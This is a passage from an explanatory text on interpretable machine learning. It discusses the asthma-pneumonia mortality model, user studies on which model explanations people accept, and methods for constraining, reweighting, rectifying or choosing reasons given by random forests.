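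Testing a group requires shuffling its columns together, so that each viewer receives another viewer's complete set of tastes. Combining the features' separate scores works less well. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) explains that adding up impurity scores favours large groups, while averaging them hides a group in which only a few features matter. For additive models, which sum a separate effect for each feature, *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) shows that a group's importance is more stable than that of its individual features. Two perfectly correlated features each got half the importance, but their combined importance stayed the same at every level of correlation.

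The analyst also has to decide which features belong together. In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) group features that are correlated among cases with the same outcome. Two features that both predict the outcome are usually correlated for that reason alone, and comparing cases with the same outcome removes this effect. Baking and crime dramas would still be correlated among people who like the documentary, because those people differ in age.

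The tests therefore show that Ben's reason reflects a real pattern in which baking stands in for age. Using this pattern to recommend a documentary does little harm, but relying on an equally real pattern in a hospital could be dangerous.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for patients with mild cases. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) describe the project in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They had records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest.

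One was a program that learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, made it more cautious by counting a death among "low-risk" patients as a worse error than a false alarm. The doctors wanted at most 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. At one setting, the rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died, which met the target.

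On one of the project's data sets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than others. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals would have admitted these patients immediately, possibly to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and get help sooner. The care worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

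A triage system based on this pattern could have sent people with asthma home, away from the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. The team assumed it had learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected that one error. But it might also have learned similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The team instead chose logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight and change it. They gave up little accuracy. Cooper and colleagues found that all eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

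Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on the same patients. It found the asthma pattern again, and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner hadn't produced rules about these conditions, so in the 1990s nobody had asked the doctors about them.

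### Why the data could not reveal the danger

The asthma rule would have done well on the tests used to rule out baking being an error or an accident. It was faithful because it was part of the model, and stable enough that three different methods found it. Removing asthma from the data wouldn't have helped much, since the model could have used wheezing or chronic lung disease instead. Caruana recommends keeping such features in the data and using a model that people can read and edit.

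The difficulty was that the hospital records could be used to estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual hospital care}),$$

but the decision to send someone home depended on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, treated at home}).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of the patients with asthma died in hospital. The records would be the same whether 8% or 30% of them would have died if they had stayed at home. Retraining, resampling and shuffling use only the records, so they would give the same results either way. Testing on new inpatients wouldn't separate the two cases either, because those patients would have received the same care.

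No one could hold treatment fixed, because none of the 46 features recorded it. Even with such a feature, a comparison would have required some patients with asthma who received less care, and there would be none if every hospital sent them all to intensive care.

Cooper and colleagues knew that their data had this gap, and they state their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They thought it would be unethical to test this by randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, so they suggested randomly giving some doctors access to the model's predictions and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They also planned to use records that included people treated at home. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived a clinical rule from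 the same 14,199 inpatients and included 2,287 inpatients and outpatients in its validation. Such records still need care, because doctors choose whom to send home.

The doctors knew from outside the records that asthma should raise the risk, so they recognised the rule as odd. They also knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma. This knowledge, along with the plan to send low-risk patients home, was enough to show that following the rule would be dangerous. An analyst without medical training can still ask a doctor whether anyone acts on a feature before the outcome occurs, and whether people would stop doing so if they followed the model.

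Sudden changes at particular values can be another clue. Caruana (2022) warns in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. The pneumonia model had small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it could be an artefact, and propose training on another sample to see whether it persists.

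The same pattern can be safe to use for a different purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will die under existing care should include asthma patients' lower risk, because the estimate doesn't change the care patients receive.

The doctors' explanation was plausible but may be incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that among critically ill patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower risk of dying within 28 days, after adjustment for other differences. Both groups were critically ill, so admission to intensive care alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Patients having an acute asthma attack, however, had higher odds of dying in intensive care. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that hospitalized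 patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without it.

Asthma, or the medicines for it, might therefore offer some protection in certain infections. Hospitals might also admit people with asthma when they are less ill, which would make their survival look better. If the protection is real, the strange rule was partly a medical discovery. The rule would still be unsafe for triage, because neither study shows how a pneumonia patient with asthma would do at home.

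## Which machine-generated reasons people accept

Ben's reason is true of his forest, includes no unnecessary conditions, and reflects a real pattern in which baking is a proxy for age, but he may still reject it. In some experiments on machine-generated reasons, people accepted explanations that were not true.

### Knowing the rule but not why it exists

Selbst and Barocas treat being able to simulate a model as the minimum for understanding it. Simulating a model means working out in your head what it will predict for a given input. Ben can do this for any viewer, but he can't learn from it why the trees use baking at all.

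Selbst and Barocas chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because the second suggests a result that is the opposite of what people expect, and they were more interested in results that people have no intuition about. The asthma rule was counterintuitive in their narrow sense, since the doctors expected the opposite, but the doctors could also explain it. Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the hospital's model had depended on skin cancer instead, which even an expert could not have explained. Ben's baking shows are more like the skin cancer, because he has no opinion about whether baking fans like the sea.

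Some critics blame mere correlations and want models to rely only on causes. Selbst and Barocas reply that people actually object to correlations that don't fit a familiar causal story. Real causes can be just as odd, especially in human behaviour, which is affected by sleep, mood and food. If an experiment proved that baking shows cause an interest in the deep sea, Ben would probably be even more puzzled.

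### Hearing a cause in a correlation

"You got this recommendation because you like baking shows" is a true causal claim about the forest. But Ben could easily hear it as a claim about people, that liking baking shows makes them like the sea. The age table contradicts that reading, since liking baking shows makes no difference within either age group.

In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2021) studied how readily people accept causal claims based only on correlations. They tested explicit claims that one thing "may be a factor that leads to" another, rather than sentences using "because", so their results apply only indirectly to Ben's case.

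Researchers took real statistics about US states and kept pairs whose correlation was above 0.7 or below −0.7. They turned these pairs into causal claims and asked 100 people whether each claim was reasonable. People accepted that low employment leads to poverty, rejected the claim that low obesity leads to high house prices, and disagreed about whether smoking leads to poor vision. Another 200 people then rated nine claims from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), with each person seeing one of four versions of the screen.

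| Shown on the screen | Reasonable claims | Hard to tell | Unreasonable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.95 | 0.04 | −1.44 |
| Claim and scatterplot | 2.04 | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| Claim, scatterplot and description of the correlation | 2.13 | 1.20 | −0.26 |
| All of these, with a warning that correlation is not causation | 1.65 | 0.62 | −0.55 |

The scatterplot showed only that two numbers rise and fall together across the states, but it made people noticeably less sceptical of claims they would otherwise have doubted. The warning significantly lowered agreement with the reasonable claims. For the other two kinds, the difference could have been due to chance.

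At the end, everyone saw a plot of child mortality against an unnamed "Variable X" and rated the statement that the plot implied X was a factor leading to high child mortality. The average rating was 1.88 among people who had seen claims with scatterplots and 1.02 among those who had also seen the warning nine times, so people still leaned towards a causal reading after repeated warnings. Law and colleagues hid the variable's name because people in a pilot study had relied on common sense about the name instead of the evidence. This suggests that Ben would object more to the word "baking" than to the use of a correlation.

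In a second experiment, 200 new people saw only reasonable claims, and the warning had no detectable effect. They trusted the system more than people in the first experiment did, with an average rating of 1.70 compared with 0.71. Law and colleagues suspect that this higher trust led them to ignore the warning. If so, a note about correlation would have the least effect in a service whose reasons usually sound sensible. In both experiments, online workers read prepared answers, and Law and colleagues excluded 123 people from the first, many for careless responses.

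### Conditions that point the expected way

People sometimes recognise the feature in a reason but think it should count the other way. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) encountered this when they trained a program to find early signs of dementia. They used patients' ages, sex, years of education and answers to two standard memory and orientation tests, one of which requires the patient to remember a name and address for several minutes.

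The program learned lists of if-then rules. One list classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street. Getting questions wrong counted as a sign of health, which made little sense to neurologists.

Pazzani and colleagues give two causes of strange conditions in learned rules. The program chooses the last conditions in a rule using only the few patients who remain, so some fit by chance, as they do in the small nodes at the bottom of a tree. Also, several tests are often about equally informative, and the program may pick a strange one that scores only slightly better than a sensible one.

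They then applied a *monotonicity constraint*, which lets a feature move the prediction in one direction only. Over 50 trials, the average results were:

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per list of rules | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Tests pointing the wrong way | 2.13 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |

Nearly half the tests in the ordinary lists pointed the wrong way, and removing them did not reduce accuracy. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every constraint, so that old age, for example, could count only as a sign of health, accuracy was still 88.1%. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's tests point the right way.

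*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), first printed in 2001, reports how willing specialists said they would be to use such rules in practice. The rules concerned dementia and the risk of intellectual disability. On average, the specialists were more willing to use the rules learned with the constraint, which were at least as accurate as the others.

This is good evidence that direction matters, because the judges were the kind of people who would have to use the rules. But the preference is an average, and it comes from two medical problems where the right direction was mostly obvious. The finding doesn't help Ben, because nobody has a firm expectation about whether liking baking should raise or lower someone's interest in the sea.

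### Features that seem relevant

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked people which of two rules was more plausible. The rules predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, whether a film had good reviews, how good life was in a city, or how many people died on a country's roads. In most pairs, one rule was longer, but both were about equally accurate on the data. Over five experiments, 390 online workers made 2,958 judgments. The researchers chose topics that people could understand without being able to tell which rules were true, so participants had to rely on common sense.

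In one experiment, separate groups rated how relevant each condition or feature was to the outcome. For the city rules, the rank correlation between relevance and plausibility was 0.29 using the average relevance of a rule's conditions and 0.31 using its most relevant condition. For the mushroom rules, where people rated whole features such as cap shape, the correlation was −0.11 for the average and 0.27 for the most relevant feature. One highly relevant condition may therefore be enough to make a rule seem plausible, even if its other conditions are less relevant. The traffic rules, which mostly used geographical groupings, showed no such effect.

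Earlier work by Paulheim suggests what people find irrelevant. Users gave high ratings to a rule that cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics have a high quality of life. They gave low ratings to a rule based on the number of records made in a city and the number of companies there, though it also separated the cities well. People also prefer rules whose conditions belong together. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that people would accept a rule combining "European capital of culture" with many book publishers more readily than one combining it with many newly founded airlines.

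Law and colleagues' results also support this. All the claims in their study rested on strong correlations, but when no plot was shown, people rated the reasonable claims 3.4 points higher than the unreasonable ones on a scale six points wide. A familiar link between feature and outcome has the widest support of any condition for accepting a reason.

It also suggests which sufficient reason to show when there are several. The viewer who likes all three kinds of programme will probably find "because you like space films and nature series" more convincing than "because you like baking shows". Ben has only one sufficient reason, so there is nothing to choose from.

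### Length

Designers of readable models usually assume that shorter is better. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs of rules. A positive correlation in the table means people preferred the longer rule.

| Topic | Rank correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Traffic deaths | 0.05 (not significant) |
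| Films | −0.01 (not significant) |

People preferred longer rules on two topics and had no clear preference on the other two. They may have preferred longer rules because a detailed description resembles what they have in mind. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda as an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

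People may also prefer longer rules because they misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means both groups, not only the people who belong to both. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with test questions that screened out people who misread "and" this way. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. A decision path is a list of conditions joined by "and", so many users may misread one.

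The researchers also tested whether people notice how much evidence a rule has. In one pair, one rule was that English-language films get bad reviews, which was true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52%. The other applied only to English-language films from 2010 and was true of 29 out of 55, or 53%. Across the film rules, people who saw such figures preferred rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference. This could be a problem for forests because every leaf in a fully grown tree is 100% pure, even if it contains only two or three training cases. Showing users these percentages would make the least reliable paths look as good as the best ones.

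Other studies have mixed results on length. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite one in which people took longer and made more mistakes with larger models, and another in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. In a third, 100 students found larger models easier to understand on a topic they knew, but preferred smaller ones on a topic they didn't. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things, since a longer rule can be harder to apply and still be more convincing.

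Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, found that people generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three. They didn't test longer ones. Their results don't support cutting every reason to the fewest possible words or showing a path with 20 conditions.

### The question the person is asking

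Ramon and colleagues also varied the form of the explanation. In their first study, 216 people compared explanations for why a consumer saw an advertisement and why an applicant was refused a loan. In the second, 960 people judged explanations for loans that were approved or refused. Each question offered a counterfactual explanation, such as a change that would have got the loan approved, and a ranked list of the features behind the decision. The features were either specific, such as the name of a basketball website, or general, such as "sports websites".

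Ramon and colleagues report the results as scores for each property of an explanation. If two explanations differ in one property, with scores $u_1$ and $u_2$, the standard choice model gives the chance that someone with average preferences picks the first as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}.$$

The table converts some of their scores in this way. The lists in its last row contain only features that counted towards the decision.

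| Preference | Advertisement | Loan refused | Laptop loan approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features over three | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Specific features over general ones | 41% | 66% | 73% |
| List of features over counterfactual | 77% | 46% | 72% |

Counterfactuals were unpopular except after a refusal, when people were about evenly split (the 46% is not significantly different from half). Ramon and colleagues had predicted this. A rejected applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, but someone who got the loan has little use for that information. The results only partly support matching the explanation to the person's question, because counterfactuals were never the clear favourite. They also suggest that Ben would rather hear what led to his recommendation than what would have prevented it.

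The preference for specific features also depended on the situation. Ramon and colleagues think people seeing an advertisement are still thinking about a purchase in general terms, while loan applicants are already dealing with details. They acknowledge that advertisements and loans differ in other ways that could explain the result.

Participants chose on behalf of an imaginary consumer, and the features always suited the decision. An advertisement for clothes, for example, came with an explanation about fashion websites. The study therefore shows which form of explanation people prefer when the content makes sense, but it can't show whether a better form would make a reason like Ben's acceptable.

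### Agreement with what the person already thinks

It is plausible that people accept reasons that match their own guesses, but there is little direct evidence for this. Ramon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people looked at a computer's classifications of texts. When a classification matched what people expected, an explanation of the factors behind it seemed appropriate. When it didn't, neither that kind of explanation nor a counterfactual one seemed appropriate.

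That experiment varied whether people agreed with the prediction, which is different from agreeing with the reason. Ben might love deep-sea documentaries and still think baking is a silly reason to recommend one. Law and colleagues come closer to testing agreement with the reason. In their first experiment, they asked people why they trusted or distrusted the system. The most common answer, given by 40.5% of participants, was that they distrusted it because some of its claims didn't make sense. Only 9% complained that it confused correlation with causation. But Law and colleagues didn't ask people for their own explanations beforehand, so they couldn't compare these with the system's.

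### Accepting explanations of a different model

Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020), in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, tested whether people would accept film recommendations with explanations that didn't describe how the recommender worked. They produced the recommendations with two models too complex for users to follow, and ran six simple recommenders on the same films. If a simple recommender also gave a film a high score, they could show that recommender's explanation, such as that the film shared an actor with one the user liked.

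The 207 participants, mostly engineering students, each named five films they liked and received recommendations. In the last part of the study, they rated every available explanation for six films on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Many people who like a film you watched also like this one | 3.83 |
| It shares actors, a genre or a director with a film you liked | 3.74 |
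| Its description is similar to that of a film you liked | 3.73 |
| "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you" | 3.66 |
| A certain percentage of people with your tastes like it | 3.59 |
| It has actors, genres or a director that you often like | 3.32 |
| It is popular | 3.26 |

The fourth explanation contains no information, but people rated it almost as highly as the best ones. Only the last two explanations scored significantly lower. Shmaryahu and colleagues suspect that the one about actors, genres and directors scored low because it was the longest, since participants later said they preferred short explanations.

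The explanation with the highest average is close to Ben's reason, because it points to a pattern in what people like and doesn't claim that the two films have anything in common. However, it links one film to another, and people might be less willing to accept a link between baking shows and the sea.

The explanations don't seem to have made people like the recommendations more. Films shown with an explanation about shared actors, genres or directors got an average rating of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for films shown without an explanation. But films that qualified for the same explanation got 4.40 even when participants didn't see it. People liked these films because they resembled others they had enjoyed. When participants had to click a button to see the explanation, they did so for only 24% of the films.

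In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said explanations should be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only quality they didn't consider important was completeness in describing how the recommender works. About half had taken a machine learning course, so their answer didn't just reflect a lack of technical interest.

These ratings measure only plausibility. Several of the explanations began "This movie was recommended to you because" and then gave a reason the complex model may not have used. The instructions at the start didn't mention explanations, and the results don't show whether people would still have accepted the explanations after learning where they came from. A service that relied on such ratings could raise its scores by replacing Ben's true reason with a false one about nature.

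### Whether to trust intuition

If people reject a reason because it sounds wrong, a developer could take the rejection as a warning about the model or as a sign that human intuition is limited.

The case for intuition is that people know many things that aren't in the training data. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule knew how hospitals treat asthma. Selbst and Barocas also discuss a model that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but mainly checked for snow in the background. Anyone who sees that explanation knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Social scientists use a similar check, called face validity, and put little trust in a measure built from variables that seem irrelevant.

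Some lawyers would turn this into a rule. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by their taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a legally protected group. They would have a court assume that musical taste stands in for the group unless the employer can show otherwise. The US Federal Reserve has similarly recommended that lenders use features with a "nexus" to creditworthiness.

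Selbst and Barocas object that musical taste might be a proxy for an unidentified trait that is a legitimate reason to hire someone. Rejecting every pattern that lacks a familiar explanation would discard real discoveries, but keeping every pattern that isn't obviously wrong would also keep some coincidences. Neither policy tests whether a particular strange pattern is real.

People also accept reasons that seem intuitive but may be wrong. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the example of the wolves and huskies, but they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. The explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. In another of their examples, a company's employees stayed longer if they had installed their own web browser. The company's chief analytics officer said that installing one showed that a person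 was an informed consumer, but that explanation could sound plausible even if the pattern was a coincidence, as the legal scholar Pauline Kim thought it might be.

In the dementia study, Pazzani and colleagues could follow intuition and ban every wrong-way condition because other rules were just as accurate. They add that if these conditions had been necessary for accuracy, people could have tolerated them, and research into why they worked might have led to new insights. Comparing accuracy with and without such conditions is therefore a sensible first step, although the asthma rule shows that an accurate pattern can still be dangerous to act on.

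Intuition is more useful for choosing which reasons to investigate than for judging whether they are true, and even then it makes people notice some doubtful reasons and miss others. Ben will object to a reason that mentions baking shows, but few people will question a model that predicts hospital deaths from surgical complications, even though that link can be just as indirect. Analysts should therefore also test a random sample of the reasons that nobody has questioned.

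## Correcting or rewording a reason people will not accept

When someone rejects a reason, a developer can change the forest, show another true reason for the same prediction, or keep the reason and explain what is surprising about it. The right choice depends on what the developer found when checking the strange feature.

| What the developer has learned | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The pattern is a coincidence, or acting on it would do harm | Change the forest |
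| The pattern is sound, and the prediction has other true reasons | Show a reason the person will recognise |
| The pattern is sound, and every true reason includes the strange feature | Keep the reason and explain the surprise |

Rewording a reason without checking it first can make things worse. If the hospitals in the asthma example had found a more convincing way to say that asthma lowers the risk of dying, doctors would have been more willing to send those patients home.

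### Removing or grouping features

Removing a feature is the simplest change, but correlated features take its place, so a viewer who objected to a reason about baking shows may get one about crime dramas instead. Removing all five tastes that vary with age would prevent this but make the forest less accurate. If the service can ask viewers their age, it can use that in place of the five tastes without losing accuracy. The reason would then be "because you are over 50", which people will understand but may like even less.

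The service could group the five tastes into one feature, the number of the five programmes that a viewer likes. This would lose no information about age, because all five tastes vary with age in the same way. The best rule using this count predicts "yes" for anyone who likes at least three, and it is as accurate as the best rule using the separate tastes. The reason becomes "you like four of the five programmes that appeal to the same people as this documentary". The count is still a stand-in for age, but it seems less arbitrary than a single taste. If some of the tastes varied with age more than others, a simple count would lose some accuracy.

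### Refusing tests that point the wrong way

When people object to the direction of a feature's effect, a monotonicity constraint can prevent that effect during training by excluding tests that would produce it.

Suppose doctors require that greater age can only raise the predicted risk of a disease. One node has 100 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, and the computer is comparing two tests for splitting them.

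| Test | Share with the disease, younger group | Share with the disease, older group | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0.450 |
| Over 50 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 0.467 |

Without the constraint, the computer would choose "over 70" because its score is lower. The constraint rules out that test because the older group has the smaller share of patients with the disease, so the computer chooses "over 50".

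Checking each test separately is not enough, because later tests could create a leaf with a 90% risk in the younger branch and one with a 10% risk in the older branch, so a patient's predicted risk might still fall with age. To prevent this, scikit-learn also sets a limit halfway between the two groups' risks, here 40%. Predictions further down the tree then cannot be above 40% in the younger branch or below 40% in the older one. The forest satisfies the constraint if every tree does.

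This limit can waste information. In the example, the tree has to vote "no" for every patient aged 50 or under, whatever their other features. A forest that averages probabilities loses less information than one that counts votes, because the leaves in the younger branch can still have different probabilities below 40%.

The loss of accuracy may still be small. Pazzani and colleagues' constrained rules for dementia lost no accuracy, but they were lists of four or five tests, so the result may not carry over to a large forest.

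Constraining the direction of a feature's effect makes sense when people have good grounds for expecting that direction. They did for asthma, but a constraint on asthma alone would not have stopped the model from learning the same pattern from related conditions. Nobody knows which direction is right for a taste for baking shows. Ben's reason would stay as it is if that taste could only raise the prediction, and allowing it only to lower the prediction would be a roundabout way of removing his reason.

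### Training under a user's preferences

A softer approach lets users say which features they would like the forest to rely on. Amit and Gur (2024), in *eXplainable Random Forest*, ask the user for a preference for each feature, which is positive for features to favour, negative for features to avoid and zero for the rest. They grow the trees in the ordinary way, then search for a set of tree weights that maximizes

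$$\text{accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{similarity}(\text{feature importance},\ \text{preferences}).$$

The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and it equals 1 when the lists are proportional. The user chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value gives the preferences more weight. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

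If the streaming service used this method to discourage reasons that involve baking, it might give Tree 1 a weight of 0.25, Tree 2 a weight of 0.60 and Tree 3 a weight of 0.15. Ana would keep her recommendation, because the trees that voted for it would have 85% of the weight. Ben would lose his, because the two trees that voted for it would have only 40%.

Amit and Gur tested the method on six public data sets, without human participants. They trained an ordinary forest on each, then set preferences against its most important features and in favour of its least important ones, which makes the test hard. On most data sets, accuracy fell gradually as $\alpha$ rose. It fell less on the two data sets with the most features, perhaps because there were more ways to replace the unwanted ones.

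On data about yeast proteins, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the average similarity only from 0.20 to 0.23, while accuracy fell from 60.5% to 59.5%. Accuracy varied by more than this one point between runs. On two data sets, importance clearly moved from the unwanted features to the favoured ones, but on data about adults' incomes it moved to features with neutral preferences.

The method can only raise or lower the weight of each tree, so the unwanted tests stay in the forest. The preferences also apply to the forest as a whole, so they may not be reflected in the reason one person receives. Amit and Gur mention an earlier method, designed for privacy, that penalizes sensitive features each time a tree chooses a test. That method changes the paths themselves, but they point out that it doesn't let users balance the penalties against accuracy.

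### Correcting a prediction after training

An expert may object to the prediction as well as the reason. The obvious response is to add the corrected case to the training data and retrain, but the new forest may still get that case wrong. Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, study a method called *rectification*, which edits the finished model so that it is certain to follow the expert's rules. All other predictions stay the same. If $f$ is true of the cases that got a "yes" from the original model, and $R_{\text{yes}}$ and $R_{\text{no}}$ are true of the cases that the expert's rules assign to each outcome, the new model predicts "yes" when

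$$(f \land \lnot R_{\text{no}}) \lor R_{\text{yes}}$$

is true. If two rules conflict over a case, neither applies and the original prediction stands. Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that for models with two outcomes, this is the only way to edit the model that meets their conditions.

In one example, a bank's model approves loans for people with high incomes who have not repaid a previous loan, and for people with low incomes who have debts. An employee adds one rule to lend to people with low incomes and no debts, and another to refuse anyone who hasn't repaid a previous loan. The corrected model lends only to people with low incomes who have repaid a previous loan.

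This is an improvement, but the new model still refuses people with high incomes who have repaid a loan, because the original model refused them and neither of the employee's rules covers them. The only sufficient reason for refusing such a person is that their income is high, which is at least as strange as anything the employee set out to fix. Rectification makes the model consistent with the rules it is given, so the result depends on how good those rules are. Coste-Marquis and Marquis assume that the expert is more reliable than the model, and they leave faulty or conflicting expert knowledge to further work.

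Rectifying a forest means applying the same correction to every tree. PyXAI's *Rectification for Random Forests*, a page in the software's manual, demonstrates this on a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The forest wrongly predicted that one defendant would not reoffend. The majority reason was that the defendant had no previous offences, had a "score factor" of 0, was not under 25 and faced a misdemeanour charge. The demonstration turns this reason into a rule that everyone who fits the description will reoffend. Applying the rule increased the forest from 89,814 nodes to 290,854, and simplification then reduced it to 60,176.

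The manual assumes that the user knows the rule is correct. A single wrong prediction would be very weak evidence that the rule is correct. The forest was wrong about roughly a third of the test cases, and the rule changes the prediction for everyone who fits the description, including people the forest had predicted correctly.

Corrections can also make a model easier to read. In PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees*, a bank employee decides that the bank should refuse loans to anyone with an income of $30,000 or less. Correcting the loan tree to follow this rule reduces it from 11 nodes to 7, because it no longer needs further tests for people with low incomes. PyXAI supports rectification only for trees and forests with two outcomes.

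The rules can come from the data instead of an expert. *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to improve both the predictions and the explanations of trees and forests. These rules need the same checks as the forest's own patterns, since they can also be coincidences.

Suppose the service rectifies Ben's forest by adding the rule that people who like baking shows, but neither space films nor nature series, should get a "no". The corrected forest recommends the documentary to anyone who likes at least two of the three. Ben loses his recommendation, and the reason is that he doesn't like space films or nature series. He would probably accept that reason, but he might have enjoyed the documentary, so the service may have given up a good recommendation to get a simpler explanation. Rectification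 is for cases where the expert is confident that the prediction is wrong.

### Choosing among true reasons

If the prediction is sound, the developer can keep the forest unchanged and look for a better reason. When a prediction has many sufficient reasons, the first one a computer finds may be a poor choice for the reader. In *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022), Audemard and colleagues propose that the software take the reader's preferences into account.

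The simplest kind of preference is a list of permitted features. A hospital might leave out medical terms that patients don't understand, and a lender might leave out features that applicants can't change, such as age. The computer starts with the person's values for the permitted features and checks whether they fix the votes of more than half the trees. If they do, it deletes unnecessary conditions as usual, and if they don't, no majority reason uses only those features. The whole procedure takes polynomial time.

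Suppose the service may cite only space films and nature series. For the viewer who likes all three kinds of programme, those two tastes determine the votes of Trees 1 and 2, so the service can truthfully say "because you like space films and nature series" without mentioning baking. For Ben, the same two features determine only the vote of Tree 2, which is "no", so any reason for his "yes" must include baking.

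A failed search can be informative. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a college applicant for whom every reason for admission includes coming from a rich hometown, which would show that the decision was biased. The quick search can't prove such bias in a forest, though, because a majority reason may have to include a condition that doesn't affect the forest's prediction. To confirm the bias, the developer needs a solver to check whether the permitted features alone determine the prediction.

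PyXAI's *Preferences* describes how users can exclude features from reasons. According to PyXAI's *Class ExplainerDT (extends Explainer)*, the software returns no reason when every reason for a tree's prediction includes an excluded feature. This is the right behaviour, because any reason without those features would be false.

Preferences can also be a matter of degree. The user can rank the features, so that the computer uses unexpected ones only when it has to, or give each feature a penalty and ask for the reason with the lowest total. If baking shows have a penalty of 5, and space films and nature series have a penalty of 1 each, "space films and nature series" totals 2 and is chosen over "baking shows", even though it is longer. Finding the majority reason with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard, so this method needs a solver.

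Audemard and colleagues tested feature penalties on forests for 22 data sets, with a limit of 60 seconds per case. They based one set of penalties on how common the feature names are in ordinary language, assuming that people understand common words better. The table shows the average number of equally good reasons per case, counting only cases where the computer could list them all.

| Prediction | Shortest reasons | Cheapest reasons, using word frequency |
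|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 41.6 | 1.0 |
| Student job placement | 50.7 | 1.2 |
| Heart disease | 41.7 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 6.0 | 2.4 |

When reasons were ranked by preference, there was often only one best reason left. On the harder data sets, the solver usually ran out of time. For predictions about the success of start-ups, it found a best reason for only 43 of 250 cases when the preferences were based on word frequency, although it always found an approximate answer. None of the preferences came from real users, so the experiment shows that preferences narrow the choice but not that people like the reasons that remain.

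### Who does the choosing

Someone who can choose which true reason to give can use that choice to mislead. The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg made a similar point in a talk that Jessica Hullman (2023) summarized on a statistics blog. A company that has refused someone a loan has little reason to reveal the basis for its decision, because the applicant might use it to get a different result. Different explanation methods give different answers for the same prediction, so the company can pick an answer that is faithful by some definition but still hides what matters. Von Luxburg concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation do not address this problem.

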